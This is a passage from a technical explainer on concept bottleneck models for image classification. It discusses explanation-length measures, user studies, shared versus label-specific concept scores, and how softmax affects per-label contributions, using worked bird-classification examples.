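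The penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't remove, as the fall from 2 to 1.5 in the table shows. Smaller weights mean smaller differences between logits, and so less confident predictions. This may partly explain why the label-free model classified De Santis and colleagues' shrike correctly but gave that label a probability of only 8%.

### Counting the concepts in an explanation

Srivastava and colleagues measure the length of explanations by the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per label:

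NEC = (1/C) Σ_j Σ_k 1{w_jk ≠ 0}.

C is the number of labels, and the term after the sums is 1 for a non-zero weight and 0 otherwise. In the three-bird example, the goldfinch and the warbler have four non-zero weights each and the cardinal has three, so the NEC is 11/3, or about 3.7.

They wanted this measure partly to make explanations readable and partly because accuracy means little without it. They proved that if a concept layer has at least as many units as the image vector has entries, a dense linear layer on top can reproduce any linear classifier of that vector, even when the concept layer consists of random numbers. They therefore compare models at an NEC of 5, and also average their accuracy over six settings from 5 to 30. These are their results with a CLIP network, including an untrained, random concept layer:

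| Model | Birds, NEC 5 | Birds, average | CIFAR-10, NEC 5 | CIFAR-10, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 66.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| LaBo | 42.0% | 59.3% | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Label-free | 31.4% | 52.7% | 84.1% | 85.4% |
| Random layer | 25.4% | 40.1% | 67.6% | 77.5% |

Explaining each label with only a few concepts reduces accuracy much more on 200 bird species than on ten everyday categories. But a small NEC doesn't reliably reveal when concepts are meaningless. When Srivastava and colleagues used a network already trained on birds, the random layer reached 68.9% accuracy with five concepts per label, well above the label-free model's 53.5%.

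On that same network, VLG-CBM appears to lose no accuracy when it uses few concepts, with 75.8% both at an NEC of 5 and on average. De Santis and colleagues found that this was because Grounding DINO had looked for each concept only in images of the labels for which a language model had suggested it. A concept suggested only for goldfinches could therefore be marked present only in goldfinch pictures, and learning it was nearly the same as learning to recognise goldfinches. When they replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to the original network's accuracy with about 1.5 concepts per decision. After they had Grounding DINO check every concept in every image, accuracy with the real concepts was 69.1% at five per decision and 72.3% on average, so using few concepts now reduced accuracy.

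De Santis and colleagues also object to the NEC itself, because it limits the vocabulary when there are few labels. With three labels and an NEC of 5, the model can use at most 15 concepts in total. But a single label may need many concepts to cover its different appearances. Images of a peeled pineapple and of a pineapple in a field have the same ImageNet label, and each needs only some of the pineapple concepts.

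Their alternative is the count per decision that they use to compare models, the number of contributing concepts (NCC). If u_k = |w_jk s_k| is the size of a contribution and u_(1) is the largest, the count for one image and one label is the smallest n for which

u_(1) + … + u_(n) ≥ 0.95 Σ_k u_k.

For the goldfinch, the sizes add up to 4.2, and 95% of that is 3.99. Yellow body and black wings together reach 3.4, and the beak brings the sum to 4.1, so the count is 3. The count is also 3 for the warbler and the cardinal. The NCC averages this count over all images and labels. With a required share of 100%, the NCC equals the NEC as long as no concept score is exactly zero.

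The choice of measure matters most when there are few labels. At an NCC of 5, the skin-lesion model, which has seven labels, gave non-zero weights to 47 concepts. At an NEC of 5, it used only 29, and its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 69.4%. For the bird model, which has 200 labels, accuracy differed by about one percentage point. A weakness of the NCC is that it averages over every label, so for a bird photograph, 199 of the 200 counts are for species that aren't in it. De Santis and colleagues note that one could instead count concepts for the predicted label only.

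*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the NEC for requiring changes to training and proposes Concept-Efficient Accuracy, a score that weighs accuracy against the number of concepts used.

### Short explanations made of wrong concepts

None of these counts depends on whether the listed concepts are actually in the picture. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, add this by combining three numbers. Sparsity is the share of concepts that the model leaves inactive for an image, precision is the share of its active concepts that human annotators also marked as present, and accuracy is the usual label accuracy. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

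Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy).

A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest part, so a model can't make up for wrong concepts with high accuracy.

Panousis and Marcos tested models on the 312 bird attributes, with concept scores either from a predictor trained on the annotations or from CLIP. In one test they kept only a fixed number of the highest-scoring concepts for each photograph:

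| Concepts kept | Trained predictor: accuracy | Trained predictor: precision | CLIP: accuracy | CLIP: precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 22.6% | 80% | 21.7% | 22% |
| 8 | 34.1% | 75% | 28.2% | 21% |
| 16 | 47.8% | 68% | 34.2% | 19% |
| 32 | 60.7% | 55% | 43.2% | 17% |
| 64 | 70.8% | 38% | 50.6% | 14% |

Shorter lists were more precise but led to worse predictions. Longer lists are less precise partly because they can contain more concepts than an image has. In the bird photographs that Panousis and Marcos show, annotators had marked about 30 attributes as present, so a list of 64 can be at most about half right. This doesn't explain the CLIP results, where even the four highest-scoring concepts were usually wrong.

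Training the model to choose which concepts to switch on for each photograph gave much better accuracy. The most successful method gives each concept a probability of being on and penalises departures from a default very close to zero. With the trained predictor, this left about 11 concepts active and reached 77.5% accuracy. With CLIP scores, it left about 14 active and reached 76.4%. Despite these similar results, precision was 54% with the trained predictor and 18% with CLIP scores, and Clarity was 0.72 and 0.38 respectively. A model can therefore classify a bird well from a short list of CLIP concepts even when most of them are features that annotators didn't see on it.

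The way the model selects concepts probably contributes to this. It is trained on the species labels to select active concepts directly from CLIP's image vector, so the pattern of active concepts can indicate the species whatever the concepts are called.

Sparsity itself has little effect on the Clarity score. Nearly all the better bird models leave more than 80% of the concepts inactive, so their sparsity values are close together. Panousis and Marcos report that removing sparsity from the formula does not change the ranking of models. The score depends mostly on precision, which requires human annotations of individual images.

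### How many concepts people can use

In the best-known attempt to measure this, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The participants saw pictures of scenes and explanations for four possible labels, each a weighted sum of concepts. As they ticked the concepts they could see, the interface updated the four totals. Three groups had 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. A fourth group saw ten example images for each label instead of concepts, and guessed the classifier's answer from those.

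| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Classifier's answer predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives how often the label with the highest total from the ticked concepts matched the classifier's answer. Random guessing would give 25%. With more concepts, people took longer and overlooked more of them, but the predictions hardly changed and were only slightly better than with example images.

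Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed people how often explanations of each length matched the classifier, then asked which length they preferred. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21%, and 64 got 6%. They conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the experiment didn't identify a length beyond which people stop understanding explanations. Nobody did the ticking task with 64 concepts, and recognition was already falling between 8 and 16. The task was also harder than reading a bar chart, because participants had to look for every concept themselves.

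Wong and colleagues tested whether short explanations help people predict a network's behaviour. They showed people five features that the network used for an unnamed label, with their weights, and asked which of three photographs best fitted the label. People picked the network's top choice 63% of the time when the last layer was sparse and 36% when it was dense, with 33% expected by chance. Five features are a good part of what a sparse layer uses for a label but very little of what a dense layer uses, which probably explains much of the difference.

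Sparsity alone does less to make people trust a model. Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people the active concepts and their contributions for 30 photographs each, and asked how likely it was that the model had classified the bird correctly. They then compared the average answers for eight models with each model's scores. The correlation was 0.97 for Clarity, 0.94 for precision, 0.63 for sparsity and −0.47 for accuracy. With only eight models, the correlations for sparsity and accuracy don't differ reliably from zero. The study did not test whether people were right to trust the models.

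More recent studies look at what people do when they can edit the concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that participants intervened less over time, which the researchers attribute to a growing understanding of the model's behavior. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used an unfamiliar task and images in which every concept was clearly visible. Participants interacted with the concepts in 33% of cases when the model got a concept wrong and 5% when it got it right, so they did notice errors. They correctly labeled 65% of the images that the model misclassified, compared with 60% in the comparison condition. But 30 of the 86 people who could edit the concepts never did anything with them.

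## Why do all labels usually share the same concept scores?

In the invented three-bird model, the goldfinch, warbler and cardinal all used the same four concept scores, but each had its own row of weights. In papers on concept bottleneck models, "shared" can describe either the list of concepts or the scores, and a model can share one without the other.

### What labels can share

A model has a shared vocabulary if its designers write one list of concepts for all labels, as Koh and colleagues did with 112 bird attributes. Zhao and colleagues divide recent models into those with a shared vocabulary and those, such as LaBo, with a separate list for each label. LaBo has 50 phrases for each of the 200 bird species, so Jiang and colleagues count 10,000 concepts.

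A model has shared scores if it computes one number per concept for an image and uses that number in every label's logit. In a CLIP-based model, the score is the dot product of the image's vector and the concept phrase's vector. Neither vector depends on the label, so the score is the same for every label.

Designers can write concepts for each label separately and still share the scores across labels. For the label-free model, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 about each label separately, then merged the answers into one list, so a phrase that GPT-3 suggested for the goldfinch can get a weight in the crow's row. In the name of Zhao and colleagues' "partially shared" concept bottleneck model, "partially shared" also describes only the vocabulary. They record which labels each concept belongs to and use this to annotate the training images. But the finished model scores each concept from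 the image alone, and its linear layer can use any of those scores for any label.

Each label has its own weights. If the goldfinch and the crow had the same weights, their logits would differ only by their constants. That difference would be the same for every photograph, so the same species would always have the higher logit.

### Recognising animals without pictures of them

Shared scores are older than concept bottleneck models. In *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. They argue that the world has tens of thousands of kinds of object, and that people have collected labelled pictures of very few. They assembled over 30,000 photographs of 50 animals to match an existing table of how strongly people associate each animal with each of 85 attributes.

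Their direct method trains one detector per attribute, using only some of the animals. When a photograph shows one of the other animals, the detectors estimate the probability of each attribute, and the method chooses the animal whose row in the table fits best. To measure the fit, it divides the probability of each table entry by how common that entry is among the training animals, then multiplies the results. Suppose the method has to choose between a zebra and a dolphin and has never seen either:

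| | Stripes | Hooves | Lives in water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability from the detector | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of training animals | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Zebra | yes | yes | no |
| Dolphin | no | no | yes |

zebra: (0.8/0.2) × (0.9/0.4) × (0.9/0.7) = 11.6

dolphin: (0.2/0.8) × (0.1/0.6) × (0.1/0.3) = 0.014

Even if a stripes detector learned from images of tigers, its score can also help classify zebras, because it computes one score per image regardless of the label.

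This is almost the same calculation as in a concept bottleneck model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and after removing the terms that are the same for every animal, what remains is

Σ_k a_jk ℓ_k + b_j.

Here ℓ_k is the detector's score before the sigmoid, a_jk is 1 if the table lists attribute k for animal j and 0 otherwise, and b_j is a constant for animal j. This is a linear layer on shared scores, with weights taken from a table of human knowledge. To add an animal, someone only has to fill in another row of the table.

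In a lecture, Gao (2016) reports that the direct method correctly identified 40.5% of the pictures of unseen animals, where guessing would give 10%. An ordinary classifier, which needs pictures of the animals it has to recognise, reached 65.9%. Lampert and colleagues also tried an indirect method, which first estimates how much the picture resembles each familiar animal and then works out the attributes from the table. It reached only 27.8%, and Gao lists the reason for this large difference as an open question.

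Face recognition researchers had a similar reason to share scores. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. It runs 65 detectors on each face, for attributes such as "round jaw" and "bags under eyes", and passes both lists of scores to a final classifier. None of the people in the test photographs appeared in training. A detector made for one person would be useless because the system has to describe strangers and compare them on the same scale. The system was right for 83.6% of the pairs, and its error rate was about 24% lower than the best earlier system's.

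Concept bottleneck models inherited this design, but they usually learn from pictures of every label and then classify new pictures of the same labels. Koh and colleagues note that earlier bottleneck models were popular for labels with few or no examples, while their own study uses this standard setting. Models first shared scores so that they could recognise unseen animals, but that reason only justifies sharing them if someone plans to add labels later.

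### Fewer detectors, with more examples for each

The bird model needs 112 concept detectors, but it would need 22,400 if each species had its own detector for each concept. Each detector is a single output unit, so if the image vector has 2,048 entries, 22,400 units need about 46 million weights. A modern graphics card can handle that many, so computing power isn't the main obstacle.

A better argument for sharing concepts is the shortage of examples. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. Each of the 112 concepts applies to at least 10 species, so even the rarest has about 300 positive examples, and an average concept has about 600. A detector for "black wings on a goldfinch" would have only 30. Those 30 would also all have the same value, because the concepts are annotated by species rather than by photograph. With no counterexamples, the detector could learn to score every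 goldfinch 1, whatever its wings looked like. The annotations that made CUB the standard benchmark therefore can't support separate detectors trained on each species.

Annotation costs money too. Kumar and colleagues needed at least 1,000 examples for each of their 65 attributes. They accepted an annotation only when three workers agreed, and collected over 125,000 annotations in a month for less than $5,000. Repeating this for every label would multiply the cost. This argument is weaker for models that use CLIP, because they can score another phrase without new annotations.

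Pooling examples from many labels can also stop a detector from relying on irrelevant features, such as the background. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting birds cut from their photographs onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so black-billed cuckoos might always appear on a forest path. In the test, they shuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoos might appear in a coffee shop.

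| Model | Species wrong after the shuffle | Concepts wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard network | 62.7% | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 48.2% | 7.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the standard network was the most accurate of the four. Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal to sharing, because a concept that applies to many species appears against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to whether the concept is present. This is plausible, but they didn't train a bottleneck with separate detectors for each species, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from sharing. The bottleneck models still got almost half the birds wrong, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to help.

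Pooling fails when all the labels with a concept have something else in common. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a wheel detector trained on cars, buses, motorbikes and trains. These are all metal, so the detector may learn to recognise metal and then miss the wheels of a wooden carriage. The correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.71 in the paper's training pictures, but only 0.17 in a new set of pictures with different kinds of objects. On the new set, the outputs of the "wheel" and "metallic" detectors still had a correlation of 0.56.

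Farhadi and colleagues reduced this to 0.28 while keeping the shared detector. They selected image features separately for each kind of object, choosing those that distinguish, for example, cars with visible wheels from cars without. Features that indicate metal don't help with this, because both groups of cars are metal. They then trained one wheel detector for all objects on the selected features. The method needs image-level annotation, so it wouldn't work with the 112 voted bird concepts, which never vary within a species.

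### Why eight concepts aren't enough for 200 birds

If all labels use the same concepts, the vocabulary could in principle be tiny. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 2^8 = 256 combinations, more than enough to give each of the 200 species its own. A linear layer could tell these combinations apart. For each species, it would give a weight of +1 to the concepts that the species has and −1 to the others, then subtract the number of concepts that the species has. Each species' logit would then be minus the number of concepts on which it differs from the image, so the species with the right combination would get 0 and all others would get less.

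Real properties don't divide the species so neatly. To separate 200 labels, the concepts have to supply log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits of information. A concept supplies a full bit only if it applies to half the species, and the average bird concept applies to about a tenth. Such a concept supplies

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits.

The minimum is then 17 concepts, but only if the concepts are unrelated. Bird attributes are related, since a bird with black wings often has a black back.

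Another problem with a short code is that a single wrong score would usually give the combination of another species. Koh and colleagues' independent model gets 3.4% of its concepts wrong. If these errors were independent of each other, all eight scores would be right in only 76% of photographs. With the model's 112 concepts, all the scores would be right in about 2% of photographs. Yet the model identifies the species correctly in 76%, because the many correct scores outweigh the few wrong ones.

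The concepts also need names, and some differences are hard to name. Farhadi and colleagues had workers annotate objects of 20 kinds with 64 attributes. Five perfect yes-or-no concepts would be enough to tell 20 kinds apart, but a simple classifier given the annotated values of all 64 attributes was only 74% accurate. Some of the errors may come from the annotations, since two workers agreed on them about 84% of the time. But a cat and a dog can also have exactly the same attributes on the list. Farhadi and colleagues added 1,000 features without names, each trained to separate one random group of objects from another. These features help a classifier, but a reader can't check them because they don't stand for any named concept.

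Zhao and colleagues use the theoretical minimum as a reference point in Concept-Efficient Accuracy, their measure of accuracy relative to vocabulary size:

accuracy / (log_r m)^0.25.

Here m is the number of concepts and r is the minimum number, which is 8 for the birds. A model with eight concepts keeps its full accuracy. The formula divides accuracy by 1.23 with 112 concepts and by 1.45 with 10,000, so LaBo's 66.8% on the birds becomes 46.1%. This penalty is mild given how much more a person would have to read.

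At the other extreme, according to Jiang and colleagues, the method in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reaches competitive accuracy on the birds with only 32 concepts. Its scores come from CLIP and can take any value, so each can carry more information than a yes or no. Jiang and colleagues still think such short lists leave out too much. They consider any number of concepts reasonable between the theoretical minimum and the number of entries in the phrase vectors, or from 8 to several hundred for the birds.

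### One meaning for every label

A person can check whether a bird has a yellow body without knowing its species. If the model gives "yellow body" a single score, researchers can check that score against the person's answer. A model with label-specific scores might give "yellow body" 0.9 for the goldfinch and 0.2 for the yellow warbler in the same photograph. Both scores describe the same bird, so it is hard to know what the 0.2 measures. It may only mean that the bird doesn't look like a yellow warbler.

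This argument depends on a concept looking much the same wherever it occurs. Chen and Grauman (2014), in *Inferring Analogous Attributes*, question this with the example of a fluffy dog and a fluffy towel. "Fluffy" means the same thing for both, but they look different, and a detector trained on both may learn only what they have in common. Nagarajan and Grauman (2018), in *Attributes as Operators*, make a similar point about "sliced". They model the attribute as a change to an object because it is hard to picture what sliced things in general look like.

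Chen and Grauman compared three ways of training attribute detectors on two large collections of pictures:

- A single detector for "fluffy" learns from all the pictures together, which was the usual practice.
- A separate detector for each category learns only from that category's pictures. This did worse than the single detector, which Chen and Grauman put down to a lack of examples and to ignoring what fluffy things have in common.
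- A detector for fluffy dogs learns from all the pictures, but mistakes on dogs cost more than mistakes on other things. Such detectors typically did better than the single one.

Complete sharing was therefore not the most accurate option, but no sharing was the least accurate. Even the weighted version needs images of a category both with and without the attribute, and only about a quarter of the combinations of category and attribute had both. For the rest, Chen and Grauman estimated the detectors from patterns among those they could train. For example, a detector for stripes on dogs can be estimated from the detectors for spots on dogs and stripes on horses.

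These results are weaker evidence against shared scores than they first appear. Chen and Grauman's detectors used fixed image features, while a deep network can learn several appearances of the same concept and map them all to one output. A bottleneck model can therefore recognise the fluff of both dogs and towels and still give a single score for "fluffy". A CLIP score is less flexible, since one phrase vector must represent the concept in every picture. The problem is small for bird colours. Keeping a concept's meaning fixed is a good reason to share scores, and it is strongest for concepts that people can judge without knowing what the object is.

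### Keeping the label out of the scores

A bottleneck is supposed to make the model describe the picture before it chooses a label. With label-specific scores, the logit becomes

z_j = Σ_k w_jk s_k^j + b_j,

and the scoring function has access to the candidate label j. Nothing in this formula stops it from giving all the concepts of label j the same score, h_j(x), which measures how much the picture looks like species j as a whole. If the weights for each label add up to 1 and the constants are zero, then

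z_j = h_j(x).

This is an ordinary classifier. The model could still print a bar for "yellow body" and another for "black wings", but the bars would only divide up a decision it had already made. Jiang and colleagues' model scores a text made up of some learned entries, the label's name and the concept. They use the same learned entries for every label and concept to prevent leakage, but the label's name can still affect the score.

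Shared scores rule out this shortcut because the model computes every label's logit from the same scores. In the bird model, 112 scores determine 200 logits. If two photographs have the same scores, the model must give them the same logits, even if they show different species. With label-specific scores, each photograph has 22,400 scores, 112 for each of the 200 species, and this restriction almost disappears.

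Limiting leakage is the reason for sharing that follows most directly from the purpose of a bottleneck. Sharing makes leakage harder but doesn't prevent it. Srivastava and colleagues proved that a large enough concept layer restricts nothing, so the argument is strongest when the concept vocabulary is small.

### Correcting a score by hand

When someone corrects a shared score, the correction reaches every label at once. Suppose that the bird in the three-bird example was partly in shadow, and a user sees that its wings aren't black. She changes the score for "black wings" from 0.8 to 0. Each logit changes by its own weight times −0.8, so the goldfinch loses 1.6, the warbler gains 1.6 and the cardinal stays the same. If she then sees that the beak isn't cone-shaped either, she can set that score to 0 as well:

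| | Goldfinch | Yellow warbler | Cardinal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original logits | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Black wings set to 0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Cone-shaped beak also set to 0 | 1.7 | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Final probability | 29% | 70% | 1% |

The goldfinch is still ahead after the first correction, with a probability of 59%, and the warbler overtakes it only after the second.

Koh and colleagues measured how much such interventions help, using the dataset's annotations as the corrections instead of recruiting people. For the knee x-rays, they used separate data to rank the concepts by how much correcting them improved the predicted grade, then corrected them in that order. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the annotations came from a single radiologist, while the grades came from two readers, with a procedure for settling disagreements.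 Koh and colleagues therefore see a hint that a radiologist and a model could do better together than either alone, but say that studies with people are needed to confirm it.

The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections, but better once all ten concepts had been corrected. Its label function had learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply. Correcting the scores slightly increased the error of a joint model that had given the concepts too little weight in training. Corrections also helped less when f was a single linear layer than when it was a three-layer network, even though the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference, which matters because most concept bottleneck models use a linear layer.

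The knee model predicts only one number, the grade, so its results show that corrections can help but not that labels should share scores. In the more relevant bird experiment, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts as a group, since a person who reports a bird's wing colour settles every wing-colour concept. The raw scores in the sequential and joint models have no fixed value for "present" or "absent", so they replaced each score with the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" or the 5th for "absent". If a part of the bird was hidden, they entered its concepts as absent.

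Correcting the bird concepts substantially improved accuracy only after several groups were corrected, partly because Koh and colleagues chose the groups at random, so many corrections had little to do with the species the model was confusing. The independent model again gained the most. The joint model whose f received probabilities also responded better to corrections than the usual joint model.

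These gains are probably larger than a birdwatcher would achieve. Koh and colleagues call them optimistic because they were measured on the assumption that people make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. The annotation is also class-level, so the "correct" values come from the species' own list of attributes, and each correction gives the model part of the answer. Once every group is corrected, the model has the right species' complete list, except for attributes of hidden parts. The independent model learned to classify from exactly these lists.

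Actual users have gained less from being able to edit the concepts. In the 2026 decision-support study described earlier, it helped people only slightly with the images that the model had misclassified.

Easier correction is mostly a convenience, since a model with label-specific scores could also offer the user a single control for "black wings" and copy her answer into all 200 scores. The copying would make sense only because the answer is the same for every species, which is the argument from fixed meaning again. Label-specific scores also allow a kind of edit that shared scores don't. Jiang and colleagues use a language model to judge which concepts can never apply to a label, and they stop those concepts from counting in that label's favour. For example, they could block "red body" for the crow but keep it for the cardinal. In a model with shared scores, setting "red body" to zero removes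 it for both birds, so a designer who wants to change only the crow has to edit the crow's weight.

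## Can shared scores show what counted for one label?

Jiang and colleagues argue that shared scores hide what a concept contributes to a particular label. To work out which labels a concept supports, they take its positive scores for the various labels in each photograph, divide them by the largest, and average the results over many photographs. This calculation is useless in a model with shared scores. "Yellow body" has a score of 0.9 for the goldfinch, the warbler and the cardinal, so the division gives 1 for all three.

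But the linear layer adds contributions, w_jk s_k, to the logits, and these do differ by label. For yellow body they are +1.8, +2.7 and −1.8, and the same kind of division gives 0.67, 1 and −1. Jiang and colleagues also object that sharing overlooks how "a single concept may contribute unevenly to different categories". This is true of scores but not of contributions, which depend on a weight matrix that they themselves describe as capturing how important each concept is for each label.

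Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, make the related complaint that when every label can use every concept, the layer may learn to recognise a tiger by the jungle around it, or a dish by its smell. This can happen, but contributions are a good way to notice it, because "jungle" appears as a long bar in the tiger's chart. A designer can then delete the weight.

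### What sharing rules out

Sharing does restrict the contributions. Divide a concept's contribution to label j by its contribution to label l, and the score cancels:

(w_jk s_k) / (w_lk s_k) = w_jk / w_lk.

This holds for every image in which neither contribution is zero, because training fixes the ratio between them. Yellow body always contributes to the goldfinch and the warbler in the ratio 2 to 3, and the photograph changes only the length of the bars. For example, a paler bird with a score of 0.3 would get +0.6 and +0.9 instead of +1.8 and +2.7.

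A birdwatcher might say that the bright yellow of one bird suggests a goldfinch, while the more olive yellow of another suggests a warbler. This model can't make that distinction because it has one number for both yellows. Whenever that number is positive, it raises the warbler's logit by more than the goldfinch's, so the yellow in a particular photograph can never count as evidence for the goldfinch over the warbler.

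Designers could get around this by adding "bright lemon-yellow body" as a separate concept with its own weights. They could also replace the linear layer with a multi-layer network, like one that Koh and colleagues tested, so that the effect of yellow can depend on whether the wings are black. The fixed ratio therefore results from combining shared scores with a linear layer. With label-specific scores, the ratio is w_jk s_k^j / (w_lk s_k^l), which can change from one image to the next even when the last layer is linear.

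### Supporting a label is not the same as favouring it

A long bar for yellow body doesn't mean that yellow favoured the goldfinch, because the warbler's bar is longer still. To see what separated the two birds, subtract one row of contributions from the other:

| | Yellow body | Black wings | Red body | Cone-shaped beak | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldfinch | +1.8 | +1.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 | 4.0 |
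| Yellow warbler | +2.7 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Contrast | −0.9 | +3.2 | 0 | +1.4 | 3.7 |

The last row contains the contrasts, (w_jk − w_lk) s_k. Their sum, plus any difference between the constants, equals the difference between the two logits. The constants are zero here. The model predicted goldfinch rather than warbler because the contrasts for the wings and the beak outweighed the contrast for yellow, which favored the warbler.

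Contrasts also convert directly into probability ratios. Under softmax, the ratio of two labels' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so the goldfinch is e^3.7, or about 40, times as probable as the warbler. Each concept multiplies this ratio by its own factor. Black wings multiply it by 24.5, the beak by 4.1, and yellow body by 0.41.

A concept can even raise a label's logit while lowering its probability. For example, after the user set "black wings" to 0 for the photograph, the goldfinch was at 59% and the warbler was close behind. If the yellow score then rises from 0.9 to 1.0, the goldfinch's logit rises from 2.4 to 2.6. The warbler's rises more, from 1.9 to 2.2, so the goldfinch's probability falls to 58%.

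*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem for a broader family of models, in which each feature adds a curve to each label's logit. A linear layer is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. When there are only two labels and a single logit, a curve shows whether the feature raises or lowers the probability, because the probability rises exactly when the logit does. With three or more labels, a label's probability also depends on the other labels' curves.

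### Softmax leaves the size of a contribution open

Suppose someone adds the same number c to the yellow-body weight of every label. Each logit then changes by c s_k, where s_k is the yellow score. The new probability of label j is

exp(z_j + c s_k) / Σ_l exp(z_l + c s_k)

= exp(c s_k) exp(z_j) / (exp(c s_k) Σ_l exp(z_l))

= exp(z_j) / Σ_l exp(z_l),

which is what it was before. This works for any c and any photograph, so no test of the model's predictions could detect the change. But the contributions are different:

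| Added to every yellow weight | Weights (goldfinch, warbler, cardinal) | Goldfinch contribution | Warbler contribution | Contrast | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2, 3, −2 | +1.8 | +2.7 | −0.9 | 7 | 17 |
| −1 | 1, 2, −3 | +0.9 | +1.8 | −0.9 | 6 | 14 |
| −2 | 0, 1, −4 | 0 | +0.9 | −0.9 | 5 | 17 |
| −2.5 | −0.5, 0.5, −4.5 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.9 | 5.5 | 20.75 |

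All four versions give the goldfinch 96%. Depending on the version, a bar chart would show yellow as strong evidence for the goldfinch, as weaker evidence, as irrelevant, or as evidence against it. The contrast is −0.9 in every row, because subtracting one weight from the other cancels c.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues take this further with a drawing of six invented models that have one feature and three labels. All the curves rise in one model, fall in another and oscillate in a third, but the six models make identical predictions. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that in deep networks, too, adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the explanation of a single label arbitrarily without changing the training loss.

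In practice, training picks one version. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, worked out which one when the loss includes a penalty on the weights. The predictions don't depend on c, so the loss is lowest when c makes the penalty as small as possible. The L2 penalty is smallest after subtracting the mean of the concept's weights over all labels. For yellow the mean is 1, which gives the second row of the table. The L1 penalty is smallest after subtracting the median, which is 2 for yellow and gives the third row. For the elastic net, the best value to subtract is always between the mean and the median, or equal to one of them.

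This result helps explain the bar charts of sparse models. In a sparse layer for 200 species, most species have a weight of zero for any given concept, so the median is already zero. Each contribution therefore compares the species with a typical one. A zero bar for yellow means that yellow counts as much for this species as for most others, but it may still strongly distinguish the species from a warbler.

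Without a penalty, c depends partly on the random starting weights. For one image, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight w_jk is (p_j − y_j) s_k, where p_j is label j's probability and y_j is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The p_j and the y_j each sum to 1 over the labels, so the slopes for one concept sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the mean of a concept's weights at its starting value.

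A common remedy is to subtract each concept's mean weight across the labels after training. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) recommends this so that a unit with equal weights for every label contributes zero. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses the same step in its proofs, since only the differences between labels' weights affect the probabilities. Subtracting the mean makes contributions comparable between models with the same labels, but they still depend on which labels are included. If a designer adds a canary label with a yellow weight of 3, yellow's mean weight rises from 1 to 1.5 and its contribution to the goldfinch halves from 0.9 to 0.45, even though the photograph and the goldfinch's own weights are the same.

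Sigmoid outputs don't have this freedom, because each label's probability depends only on its own logit. Subtracting 2.5 from every yellow weight would lower the goldfinch's logit from 4.0 to 1.75 and its sigmoid probability from 98% to 85%. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) proposes a sigmoid branch for this reason, in a method that draws heatmaps of the image regions supporting a label. Jiang and colleagues also train their model with a sigmoid for each label, so its contributions have a definite size. Their label-specific scores wouldn't be enough on their own, because with a softmax, the function that computes those scores could still add the same amount to every logit without changing the probabilities.

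### Where a score counts from

A contribution of 1.8 for a yellow score of 0.9 measures the effect of yellow compared with a score of 0. That is a natural starting point if 0 means "no yellow at all". But the rescaling described earlier subtracts the training mean from every score, as Friedman and colleagues do in all their models. If the mean yellow score is m, then

w_jk s_k = w_jk (s_k − m) + w_jk m.

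The second term is the same for every photograph, so it moves into the label's constant. With a mean of 0.3, yellow's contribution to the goldfinch drops from 1.8 to 1.2 and its contribution to the warbler from 2.7 to 1.8. The contrast shrinks from −0.9 to −0.6. The remaining −0.3 is now part of the difference between the constants and is no longer attributed to any concept. The total is still 3.7.

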